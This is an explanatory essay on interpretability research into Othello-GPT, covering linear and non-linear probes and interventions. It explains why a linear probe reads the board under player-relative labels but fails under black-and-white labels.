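# Whether game-playing neural networks represent the board by player or by colour

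## Othello-GPT and the tools used to read it

A neural network can learn to predict the moves of a board game from game records alone. In several cases, researchers have found that such a network keeps a record of the position in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and prediction. That record can take more than one form. If a black disc lies on the square D4, the network may store "black disc on D4", which stays true until a player flips the disc. It may instead store "my disc on D4", where "my" refers to the player about to move, so the entry changes every turn while the disc stays black. Both forms describe the same position, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But a researcher who searches the activations for one form can miss the other, as happened with a small network called Othello-GPT.

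### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, two black and two white discs occupy the four centre squares at the start, and Black always moves first. Every move must trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every disc that the move traps must then flip to the mover's colour.

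The sample game that accompanies the rules shows how quickly colours change. Black opens on C4, which traps the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White answers on C3, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. Discs never leave their squares, so a list of the moves shows which squares are full. A disc's colour is harder to work out, because it depends on every flip since the disc was placed.

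A player who cannot trap any of the opponent's discs must pass, and the opponent moves again. Passing is not allowed otherwise. Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones until the first pass, which reverses the pattern. The game ends when neither player can move, sometimes with squares still empty.

### The network and its training

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) had earlier taken a similar approach to chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They gave a language model an unfinished game and the starting square of the next move. After training on their largest set of games, the model named a legal destination in 97.7% of cases. They tested the model only through such prompts and did not examine how it represented the board.

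Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took up that question with Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a much smaller version of the transformers behind current language models. It has eight layers, eight attention heads in each layer and a width of 512 numbers, which comes to about 25 million parameters according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its input is a sequence of moves, each represented by one of 60 tokens. There is one token for each square on which a player can place a disc; the four centre squares need none because they are full from the start. The input gives only the squares played, not who placed each disc, which discs flipped or whether a player had to pass. The vectors that represent the tokens start out random, so nothing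 in the set-up marks C4 as a neighbour of B4.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. At each point in a game, the network receives the moves so far and assigns a probability to each token as the next move. Training adjusts its weights to make the move that followed more probable, whether or not that move helps a player win. Because the moves are random, the earlier moves can't reveal which legal move comes next, so the network does best by spreading its probability over only the legal moves. The obvious way to do that is to work out the position and whose turn it is, because White often can't play on a square where Black can.

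On games that Li and colleagues held back from training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retested the released network on 1,000 random games and found that its top prediction was legal at 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. After a forced pass, the figure was 98.67%. The error rate there was more than twenty times higher, but still low for a situation that the input does not mark.

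Li and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of cases. This network had far fewer games to learn from than the first, and their players were trying to win, so the result does not show which difference explains the gap in error rates. Later researchers have mostly worked on the network trained on random games, and the name Othello-GPT usually refers to that one.

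A low error rate could come from memorising games, so Li and colleagues prepared another 20 million random games and left out every game that begins on C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. (Their board labels mirror the Federation's, so their openings C5, D6, E3 and F4 correspond to the Federation's C4, D3, E6 and F5.) A network trained on the remaining three quarters of the game tree still erred in only 0.02% of cases on move sequences absent from its training data, which recall of whole sequences cannot explain. Some of the test positions may still have appeared in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the network receives only moves, so it has no boards to memorise.

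### Probes and their baselines

The error rate leaves open how the network arrives at its predictions. To find out, researchers examine the vector of 512 numbers that the network holds at each point in the game. This vector starts as the embedding of the latest move, and each layer then updates it in two steps:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \text{Att}_h^{l}(x_{\le t}^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

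Here $t$ is the place in the move list and $l$ is the layer. An attention head (Att) fetches information only from the current and earlier moves. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on the vector of a single move. Both add their output to the vector without erasing its earlier contents, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for the 60 tokens. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that any weighted sum of the stream's entries splits into one contribution per component. If a weighted sum can be used to read off the colour of a disc, researchers can therefore trace which heads and layers supplied the information.

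A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors while Othello-GPT's own weights stay fixed. It learns to name the state of one square, which is either empty or holds one of two kinds of disc, and a short program that replays the game supplies the right answers. A linear probe computes

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ contains 512 weights for each of the three labels. The multiplication gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Each label thus corresponds to a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the probe chooses the label whose direction gives the largest score. A non-linear probe has a hidden layer in between:

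$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

The matrix $W_2$ forms a set of intermediate sums, the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero, and $W_1$ combines the results. This lets a probe detect, for example, that exactly one of two features is present, which no single weighted sum of the two can do.

The same flexibility makes a probe's success harder to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, may have computed the board. *Excess Separability* (2026), which reviews the debate over probing, notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that follows from the input, and in Othello the whole position follows from the moves. A linear probe can compute much less, so its success is better evidence that the network computed the board. Its failure is weak evidence that the network does not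 represent the board, because it shows only that no weighted sum at that layer separates the particular labels the researcher chose.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. A probe that always answers "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and the linear ones misread between 26.7% and 28.9% of squares, depending on the layer. They did far better than the constant guess, even though the network had learned nothing. A random network still preserves some information about the moves in its input, and adding up those moves shows which squares are full. Without this comparison, a researcher would credit training with accuracy that comes from the architecture.

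Hewitt and Liang proposed another baseline, the control task, in 2019. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's.

$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

If the difference is small, the probe's score may come from its own capacity. Garg leaves the network out and trains classifiers on summaries of the move list. A classifier given only the move number and the square's location reaches 62% accuracy. Adding who placed a disc on the square and how long ago raises this to about 80%, without simulating any flips. This baseline is harder to beat than the random network, and it is more informative for Othello because flips are the part of the position that takes real computation. The 80% figure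 is a lower estimate, since a summary that approximated flips with a rule of thumb would score higher.

### Interventions

A probe that beats every baseline still establishes only a correlation, because the activations might encode the position even if no later step uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations partway through a run so that they encode a different position, then look at which moves the network predicts. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares this to moving some of the seeds that a crow keeps on a windowsill in the pattern of the current Othello game. If the crow then announces a move that is legal only in the rearranged position, the seeds were part of how it chose its move.

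In the version by Li and colleagues, the researcher starts from a position $B$ and picks a target position $B'$ that differs on one square, say with the white disc on E6 turned black. The list of moves in the input stays as it was. The change applies to the vector at the latest move:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Gradient descent adjusts the activations, rather than the probe's weights, in repeated small steps until the probe outputs $B'$. Li and colleagues make the change at a chosen layer and at every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise use information that the first edit did not change. Nanda and colleagues use a shorter procedure that a linear probe makes possible. They add a multiple of the wanted label's direction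 to the residual stream.

Both studies score the outcome in the same way. If $N$ moves are legal in $B'$, they take the $N$ most probable predictions and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The baseline is the same count for predictions made without the edit. If the probe had found information that the network does not use, the edit would make little difference, and the network would still predict the moves legal in $B$.

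Li and colleagues concluded from probes and interventions that Othello-GPT represents the board and that its predictions depend on this representation. They also concluded that the representation is essentially non-linear, because linear probes did poorly at telling black, white and empty squares apart. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and then his paper with Lee and Wattenberg, overturned the second conclusion by showing that a linear probe reads the board well when its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". *MetaOthello* (2026) has since found that linear probes can also read the board under these labels in networks trained on variants of the game.

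## Absolute labels, player-relative labels and the side to move

Black-and-white labels can be converted to mine-and-yours labels, and back, using a single bit, the side to move. When Black is to move, black pieces are "mine" and white pieces are "yours", and when White is to move, the assignment is reversed.

### Two labellings and one bit

For each square, let $c$ be the colour of its disc: $+1$ for black, $-1$ for white and $0$ if the square is empty. Let $s$ be the side to move: $+1$ if Black places the next disc and $-1$ if White does. The absolute labels BLACK, WHITE and EMPTY are the three values of $c$. The player-relative label is the product

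$$r = c \cdot s$$

where $+1$ means MINE, $-1$ means YOURS and $0$ means EMPTY. A black disc is MINE when Black is to move, and a white disc is MINE when White is to move. The word is shorthand for a product of $+1$ and attributes no point of view to the network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, note that most people would picture the board in black and white. A human player keeps one colour for a whole game, however, while the network predicts moves for both sides in turn.

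Since $s$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, its square is 1, and multiplying both sides of the formula by $s$ gives

$$c = r \cdot s$$

If we know the side to move, we can convert absolute labels to player-relative ones and back. The number of discs on the board often shows whose turn it is. The game starts with four discs and Black to move, and every move adds one disc, so until a player passes, the number of discs is even exactly when it is Black's turn.

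The dispute over Othello-GPT is therefore about the format of the information. A network that holds $c$ and $s$ has the same information as one that holds $r$ and $s$. The two networks differ in which label a later layer or a simple probe can read directly, and which it has to compute by combining two quantities. Nanda guessed that the non-linear probe in the original study read the turn and the relative colour, then combined them itself to get black and white.

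### Two moves in both labellings

Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black discs start on D4 and E5, and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens on C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between C5 and the black disc on E5, so it turns black. White answers on C6, which traps the disc on D5 diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it white again.

| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C6, Black to move |
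|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, MINE | black, YOURS | black, MINE |
| D5 | white, YOURS | black, YOURS | white, YOURS |
| E4 | white, YOURS | white, MINE | white, YOURS |
| E5 | black, MINE | black, YOURS | black, MINE |
| C5 | EMPTY | black, YOURS | black, MINE |
| C6 | EMPTY | EMPTY | white, YOURS |

Neither player touches D4, yet its relative label changes on every turn. D5 changes colour on every turn, yet it reads YOURS throughout.

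The same pattern holds for any move that hands the turn to the other player. Let $r'$ be the relative label after the move. The turn changes sign, so for each kind of disc:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untouched disc:}\quad & r' = c \cdot (-s) = -r \\
\text{flipped disc:}\quad & r' = (-c)\cdot(-s) = r \\
\text{new disc:}\quad & r' = s \cdot (-s) = -1
\end{aligned}$$

After a move, untouched discs change label because the other player is now the side to move. The flipped discs were labelled YOURS before the move, since a move only flips the opponent's discs. They keep that label, and the new disc also gets it, because they all belong to the player who has just moved, who is now the opponent of the side to move.

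A move therefore changes absolute and relative labels on different sets of squares. Black's move to C5 changes the absolute labels of two squares (C5 and D5) and the relative labels of four (C5, D4, E4 and E5). Late in a game, most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so nearly every relative label changes each turn.

Player-relative labels alternate with each move, but this requires no extra rewriting in a transformer. As Nanda points out, a transformer has to work out the board at every place in the move list in parallel, within a fixed number of layers. It therefore has no earlier board to overwrite. The greater stability of absolute labels would be a reason for a network to use them if it carried a board forward and corrected it after each move.

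### Why legal moves depend only on the relative board

Chessprogramming wiki's *Othello* gives the rule for a legal move in terms of the player's own pieces and the opponent's, without naming a colour. To write the rule in absolute colours, take an empty square $x$. A move there is legal if, in at least one of the eight directions $d$, there is a run of $k \geq 1$ discs such that

$$c(x+d) = \dots = c(x+kd) = -s \quad\text{and}\quad c(x+(k+1)d) = s$$

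Multiplying everything by $s$ turns this into

$$r(x+d) = \dots = r(x+kd) = -1 \quad\text{and}\quad r(x+(k+1)d) = +1$$

and the turn has disappeared from the condition. Black's opening on C5, for example, is legal because D5 is YOURS and E5 is MINE. In absolute labels, the same pattern needs two descriptions: white on D5 and black on E5 if Black is to move, or black on D5 and white on E5 if White is.

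If every disc changes colour and the turn changes too, $r$ and the legal moves therefore stay the same. Changing only the turn can change every legal move. At the start, Black can play on C5, D6, E3 or F4, but if White were to move with the same discs on the board, the legal squares would be C4, D3, E6 and F5. The relative board is enough to work out the legal moves, but with the absolute board one also needs to know whose turn it is.

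Flips follow the same symmetry as legal moves, so a position and its colour-swapped twin allow exactly the same continuations, including forced passes. For a network trained on random legal moves, the relative board contains everything about the position that affects later moves. The absolute board and the turn together contain one more bit, for which player is Black, but that bit has no predictive value.

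The training data don't contain the colours either. If White always moved first and the four centre discs swapped colours, every game would produce the same list of squares. Hazineh and colleagues summarise the rules with White going first, contrary to the official rules, but with the centre discs swapped this would not change any training example. From a list of moves, a network can at most learn whether a disc belongs to the player who moved first. That property is as stable as a colour, so a network can still learn absolute labels, but the prediction task doesn't require them.

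Hazineh and colleagues conclude that "mine" and "yours" are the more natural labels, because the rules for a legal move require nothing else. Nanda and colleagues make a similar remark in a footnote, but describe the choice as sensible "in hindsight". That qualification is fair, because Nanda found the labels by looking at individual neurons and recognised only afterwards how well they suit the game. The symmetry explains a result researchers already had, which is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

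### Storing the colour and the turn separately

The symmetry establishes what a correct prediction depends on. Concluding that the activations contain $r$ also requires assuming that a network stores a quantity in the form its last step uses. Ordinary Othello programs show that this isn't necessarily true.

Yamana's *Egaroucid Technical Explanation* describes an Othello engine that stores a position as two 64-bit numbers, one marking the player's own discs and the other marking the opponent's. The engine generates legal moves from this relative board. A sample program for the programming language Frink instead stores each disc as a fixed positive or negative number, which it compares with the sign of the player to move only when it tests a capture. A Carleton College program that runs games between two players also keeps one board, and passes the mover's colour to the legal-move function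 as a separate argument. All three programs apply the same rule for legal moves, which does not determine how they store the board.

A network could work like the Frink program, keeping $c$ and $s$ apart for most of its layers and combining them only when it scores the moves. As long as nobody passes, $s$ could be available early, because it depends only on whether the current place in the move list is odd or even. Nanda suggests that the difference between the average vectors for even and odd places would give a direction for "I am playing white". In a later replication, *othello gpt 0* (2025), the vectors that mark each place in the list also seemed to record whether the place was odd or even.

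Combining disc colour with the turn late would be less efficient. The network could multiply each disc's colour by the turn, which still produces $r$ but in a later layer, or it could keep two detectors for every capturing pattern, one for each side to move. It is hard to judge from the rules alone how much this matters, because each of the eight layers has 2,048 neurons and the network may have capacity to spare.

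The network can also hold both formats at once, so evidence for the relative board would not rule out an absolute one. Nanda estimates that the board takes up about 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, with one per square for whether it is empty and another for whose disc it holds. EMPTY is the same in both labellings, so a copy of the absolute colours would need at most 64 more dimensions.

The symmetry is a good reason to try relative labels. The alternative is that the network combines colour and turn late, in which case linear probes should find absolute labels in the early layers and relative labels only near the end.

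### Forced passes and parity labels

The update rule holds only when the turn changes after each move. If the opponent has to pass, the same player moves again and $s$ keeps its sign, so the rule reverses. Untouched discs keep their labels, flipped discs go from YOURS to MINE, and the new disc is MINE.

Researchers have often avoided this complication by assigning MINE and YOURS according to whether the move number is odd or even. These are parity labels. After $m$ moves and $k$ passes, the actual side to move is $(-1)^{m+k}$, whereas parity labels use $(-1)^m$. Hence

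$$r_{\text{parity}} = c \cdot (-1)^m = (-1)^k \cdot r$$

The two labellings agree after an even number of passes, including none. After an odd number, they disagree on every disc but still agree on the empty squares.

Nanda first relabelled the board by parity, multiplying the positions in each game by an alternating series of $+1$ and $-1$. He had already removed games with passes from his data, so this gave the same labels as tracking the player to move. Nanda and colleagues also define MINE by odd and even timesteps. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, instead relabels each board from the perspective of the player who will move next, and notes that forced passes make this subtler than switching every other position.

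Baldwin describes the two kinds of disc as belonging to "the color about to place a disc" and the colour that has just placed one. After a pass, these are the same colour, so YOURS has to mean the opponent of the side to move, whoever moved last.

Passes are rare early in a game. According to Keller, in *Reversi*, the earliest pass after which play continues comes after eight moves, when Black has no legal square and White plays again. Yamana's counts of possible lines of play agree. The totals are the same up to length eight, whether or not a pass counts as a move. At length nine, the total is 3,005,288 if passes count as moves and 3,005,320 if they don't.

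Parity labels are sometimes wrong for Othello-GPT because its input leaves out passes. If each pass took up a place in the move list, as in the first way of counting, odd and even places would always match Black and White, and the two labellings would never differ.

In extreme cases, parity labels often differ from the actual side to move. Keller reproduces a game, constructed by the British player Aubrey de Grey, in which Black makes twelve moves in a row while White passes eleven times. Black is to move after each pass, but the parity labels change sides with every disc, so they are wrong for every other position in the run. Baldwin, however, calls passes rare in human play and occasional in randomly generated games, so the choice of labelling hardly affects a probe's average accuracy. Researchers can tell whether a network follows the actual turn or just the move number only from positions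 after an odd number of passes.

### Relative colour and relative squares

A relative label changes a disc's name but not its square. A player-relative representation can also rotate or mirror the board so that the side to move always plays from the same edge. This matters in chess, where the two sides' pawns advance in opposite directions, but adds nothing in Othello, where captures work the same way in every direction.

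The Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* describes the changes needed to swap the colours in a chess position and leave the side to move with the same options. The operation switches the colour of every piece and the side to move, and mirrors the board across the line between the fourth and fifth ranks, so a white pawn on c2 becomes a black pawn on c7. It also exchanges the two sides' castling rights and moves any en passant square (where a pawn can capture one that has just advanced two squares) from the sixth rank to the third, or from the third to the sixth.

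Let $\pi_s(x)$ be $x$ itself when White is to move and the mirror image of $x$ when Black is. The relative colour at square $x$ on the mirrored board is then

$$v(x) = s \cdot c(\pi_s(x))$$

A program can mirror the board with very little computation. If the squares are numbered from 0 (a1) to 63 (h8), rank by rank, six binary digits identify each square, three for its rank and three for its file. Flipping the three rank digits, so that each 0 becomes 1 and each 1 becomes 0, mirrors the board and sends c2 to c7. Flipping all six rotates the board by 180 degrees and sends c2 to f7. Rotation also sends White's king from e1 to d8, but Black's king starts on e8, so a program that rotates the board has to treat castling separately.

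The Chessprogramming wiki records several uses of these operations. One idea is to flip the position after every move, so that the program only has to generate moves for White. An early program, MicroChess, did something similar but rotated the board by 180 degrees. The programmer Reinhard Scharnagl proposed keeping a normal board and a flipped one and updating both. Colour flipping also helps to find bugs, because an evaluation made from the mover's side should give a position and its flipped version the same score.

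In a chess network, the label "my pawn on e4" is ambiguous. If the board uses relative colours but fixed squares, the label refers to e4 whoever is to move. If the network also mirrors the squares, its entry for e4 describes e5 when Black is to move. A linear probe trained on fixed squares could then fail even though the network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours".

An Othello network could also mirror its squares, but this would not help it. Its input tokens and output scores both refer to fixed squares, so it would have to undo the mirroring before every prediction.

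## Which labels a linear probe can read

Li and colleagues trained their probes only on absolute labels. They paired the network's vector after each of the eight layers with the true state of each square, trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified after each layer.

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship games | Linear, random legal games | Non-linear, random weights | Non-linear, championship games | Non-linear, random legal games |
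|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

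The linear probes are only slightly more accurate on the trained networks than on the random one, and their error never falls below 20%. The non-linear probes misclassify as few as 1.7% of squares. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and no standard deviation exceeded 0.1 percentage points, so the gap is not due to chance.

Adding a hidden layer to the probe lowers its error on the random network by less than three points. If the probe could work out the board from the moves by itself, it should have done better there. This suggests the non-linear probe relies on something the network learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a way that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

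The first half of that conclusion has held up, but the second half assumes that the network represents the board in terms of black and white. Nanda thought the results could mean either that the network has a truly non-linear representation of the board, which its later layers can use directly, or that it stores simpler features linearly and the probe computes the colours from them. He expected the second, but counted the successful interventions as moderate evidence for the first. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, had thought the representation was non-linear.

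### A neuron with alternating colours

Nanda came across the relative labels while studying single neurons. He changed the latest move in a game so that one legal square became illegal. He then copied the activations of individual neurons from the original run into the altered one to see which restored the original prediction. One neuron in layer 5 recovered 75% of the difference.

To find out what this neuron responds to, Nanda collected the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, in which it was most active. Some had a white disc on one particular square and a black disc on its diagonal neighbour, and others had the same two discs with the colours reversed. Within a game, the colours depended on whether the move number was odd or even. When Nanda reversed the colours on every other move and averaged the boards, the result clearly showed an opponent's disc on the first square and one of the mover's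 own on the second. A few other neurons also showed a clear pattern only after the colours were reversed in this way.

Nanda wrote in his notes that because the game is turn-based, training a linear probe across successive moves might make it fail. He tested the idea without examining more neurons first.

### Probes trained on one side's turns

Nanda kept the labels black, white and empty, and trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's, because relabelling every other position seemed harder to code. He used four million games and the vectors after layer 6. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate.

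This result shows that a linear probe can read the board once the side to move is fixed, but not which of the two labellings it reads. If Black is to move in every training position, then $s = +1$ and $r = c$, so a probe for colours and a probe for relative labels would give the same outputs.

Applying the probe trained on Black's turns to White's turns can show which labelling the activations encode. If they encode colours, the probe should still classify the discs correctly. If they encode relative labels, it should label black discs white and white discs black, and swapping those two outputs should correct the errors. Nanda found that the probe transferred fairly well after the swap but was less accurate on the corners. Corners usually stay empty for much of a game, so the probe may have had too few examples of filled ones, but Nanda did not test this explanation.

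The probes' weights also suggest that the network represents the board by player rather than by colour. For each square, Nanda subtracted the direction for white from the direction for black. The result for Black's turns was nearly the negative of the result for White's turns. If the network represented the board by colour, the two should have been nearly equal.

Nanda tested the transfer on only 100 games and left out the first and last five moves of each. His data also contained no passes, so these results can't distinguish player-relative labels from parity labels. He later said it would have been cleaner to train one probe on all moves with relative labels.

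### Accuracy layer by layer

Nanda and colleagues did this for every layer. They had 3.5 million games for training, but the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They used 512 games to decide when to stop training and another 1,000 to measure accuracy. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe read correctly, with the vectors numbered as in their paper.

| Vector | Linear, absolute | Non-linear, absolute | Linear, relative |
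|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear probe reaches 99.6% accuracy with relative labels, which mark pieces by player, but at most 75.0% with absolute labels, which mark them by colour. The non-linear probe reaches 98.7% with absolute labels, slightly less than the linear probe reaches with relative ones.

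The first row probably compares different places in the network. The two absolute probes score about as well there as a baseline of 61.8%, which always names the most common state of a square at a given move number. Probes on the embedding, before any layer has run, should score about this well, because the embedding contains only the latest move and its place in the list of moves. The relative probe's 90.9% can't come from the embedding, because a probe there distinguishes empty from filled squares only 76.8% of the time, as Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. Hazineh and colleagues measured 90.8% after the first layer of their own network, so the relative column seems to be shifted by one layer. If so, the relative probe leads the non-linear one by only one or two points after most layers, but it still leads the linear absolute probe by at least 16 points after every layer.

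Nanda and colleagues report an oddly low accuracy of 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a network with random weights, whereas Li and colleagues' figures imply 71% to 73%. A trained probe should at least learn to answer "empty" for every square, which scores well above 37%, so Li and colleagues' baseline is safer to use.

The results across layers are evidence against the idea that the network stores colours and the turn separately and combines them late. A linear probe can't read absolute labels at any layer, but it can read most of the relative board after the first layer. Some of that early accuracy doesn't require working out which discs have been flipped, since Garg's classifiers reached about 80% from the record of who placed each disc and when. The probe's accuracy then rises from about 91% to more than 99% over the later layers.

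Linear probes can easily detect empty squares, because EMPTY means the same thing in both labellings. According to Nanda and colleagues, a linear probe distinguishes empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy once the first layer's attention heads have run. They also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and these scored 97.1% on F1, a measure that counts both missed flips and false alarms. Whether a disc has just flipped doesn't depend on how its colour is labelled, so this result fits either labelling. The absolute probes fail specifically at distinguishing black discs from white ones.

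### Why alternating labels defeat a linear probe

Suppose the network stores relative labels along a direction $v$, and a black disc stays unflipped for several moves. The disc contributes $+v$ to the activations when Black is to move and $-v$ when White is, but the probe must output "black" both times. Over many turns, the contributions from black discs and from white discs each average out to roughly zero, so the probe has no direction that separates the two.

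To make this precise, consider one square that holds a disc, so that $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose the activations are

$$x = r\,v + s\,u + \text{other terms}$$

where $u$ is the direction for the side to move. A linear readout with weights $w$ takes the value $a r + b s$ from the first two terms, where $a = w \cdot v$ and $b = w \cdot u$ measure how far the readout overlaps with each direction. The colour is $c = r s$. Since $r^2 = s^2 = 1$, the average product of readout and colour is

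$$E[(a r + b s)\,r s] = a\,E[s] + b\,E[r]$$

The covariance subtracts the product of the two averages:

$$\text{Cov}(w \cdot x,\, c) = a\,E[s] + b\,E[r] - \big(a\,E[r] + b\,E[s]\big)\,E[c]$$

Black and White take about equally many turns, so $E[s]$ is close to zero. If MINE and YOURS are also about equally common, $E[r]$ is close to zero and so is the whole expression. No choice of the weights $a$ and $b$ changes this, even though the activations contain both $r$ and $s$, which together determine the colour exactly.

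On a plane with axes $r$ and $s$, the black discs lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the white discs at the other two corners of the square, so no straight line separates them. A line could still put three of the four corners on the correct side, but minimising the usual cross-entropy loss does not produce such a line when the four corners are equally common. The loss is then smallest with all weights at zero, where the probe gives black and white equal probability.

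We can check this explanation against the measured accuracy. Suppose the probe identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc. Li and colleagues give 52.95% as the score for always answering "empty", so the expected accuracy is

$$0.5295 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4705 \approx 76.5\%$$

Counting discs gives a somewhat lower figure. After $t$ moves, $60 - t$ squares are empty, so an average of 30 of the 64 squares (47%) are empty over the first 59 moves of a full game. The expected accuracy is then 73.4%. The 52.95% may instead be the share of filled squares, although Li and colleagues also write that the constant guess is wrong 47% of the time.

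On either count, the linear absolute probes perform about as well as the explanation predicts. Nanda and colleagues measured an accuracy of at most 75.0%, and Hazineh and colleagues at most 75.8%. The best linear probe in the original study reached 79.6%, so if it made no mistakes on empty squares, it classified the colour of roughly 60% of discs correctly. The reason for its higher score is unclear.

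A probe should do slightly better than guessing, because new and flipped discs are always YOURS, which leaves the two labels slightly unbalanced. After Black's opening move, for example, four discs are YOURS and only one is MINE. A probe can therefore gain a little by predicting "black" whenever White is to move, without any information about the individual disc. This gain comes from the term $b\,E[r]$ in the formula.

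Garg tested how much the network's activations add to a summary of the moves that records where discs were placed but leaves out flips. Adding the activations to a linear classifier that used the summary lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for absolute labels and raised it by 18 points for relative labels. The relative probe closed 93% of the gap between the summary's accuracy and a perfect score, while the absolute probe scored slightly below the summary. A linear probe on absolute labels therefore gives no evidence about whether the network computes the flips.

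### What a colour code would have looked like

One might suspect that relative labels are simply easier to learn. The formula suggests otherwise, because it works equally well in reverse. If the network stored colours linearly, so that $x = c\,v + s\,u$ plus other terms, a probe for relative labels would have to predict $r = c s$. The average product of its readout and the label would be

$$E[(a c + b s)\,c s] = a\,E[s] + b\,E[c]$$

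This is also close to zero when turns and colours balance. The absolute probe would then have succeeded, while the relative probe would have stayed near 75%.

If a network stored both the relative and the absolute board linearly, both probes would succeed. The absolute probe's failure is therefore evidence against a full linear copy of the colours alongside the relative board, which the relative probe's success alone doesn't provide. The network could still hold a partial copy, or a non-linear one that it uses for some other purpose.

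*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks more directly for a second linear copy of the board. A linear probe after layer 5, trained on 50,000 games, reads 99.4% of squares correctly in 10,000 test games. Only the differences between the probe's three label directions matter, because adding the same amount to all three label scores leaves the softmax output unchanged. Two of these differences determine the third, so the paper removes two from the activations and trains a new probe on what is left. Accuracy drops to 33%, which the paper takes to confirm that the representation is unique.

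I would expect a retrained probe to score above 33% even with no information about the board, simply by predicting "empty" everywhere. A score of 33% would make sense if the test weighted the three labels equally, but otherwise it may indicate a problem in retraining. The drop still supports the claim that most of the linearly readable information about the board lies along the directions the first probe found.

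### How the non-linear probe may recover colours

The non-linear probe reads colours from the same activations, so it must combine features in a way that a linear probe can't. Nanda speculated that it extracts two features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and computes their exclusive or (XOR). The disc is black if exactly one of the two statements is true, and white otherwise.

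A probe with a hidden layer can do this easily. One way is to use two hidden units:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(r + s) + \text{ReLU}(-r - s) - 1$$

If $r$ and $s$ are equal, the two units add up to 2 and $c = 1$, which means black. If they are opposite, both units are zero and $c = -1$, which means white. For an empty square, $r = 0$ and the formula gives $c = 0$.

The accuracy figures are consistent with the non-linear probe deriving colours from the relative board. If so, it should be no more accurate than a good probe of the relative board, and its accuracy does stay slightly below that of the linear relative probe. It also does poorly on a random network, which has not computed a relative board.

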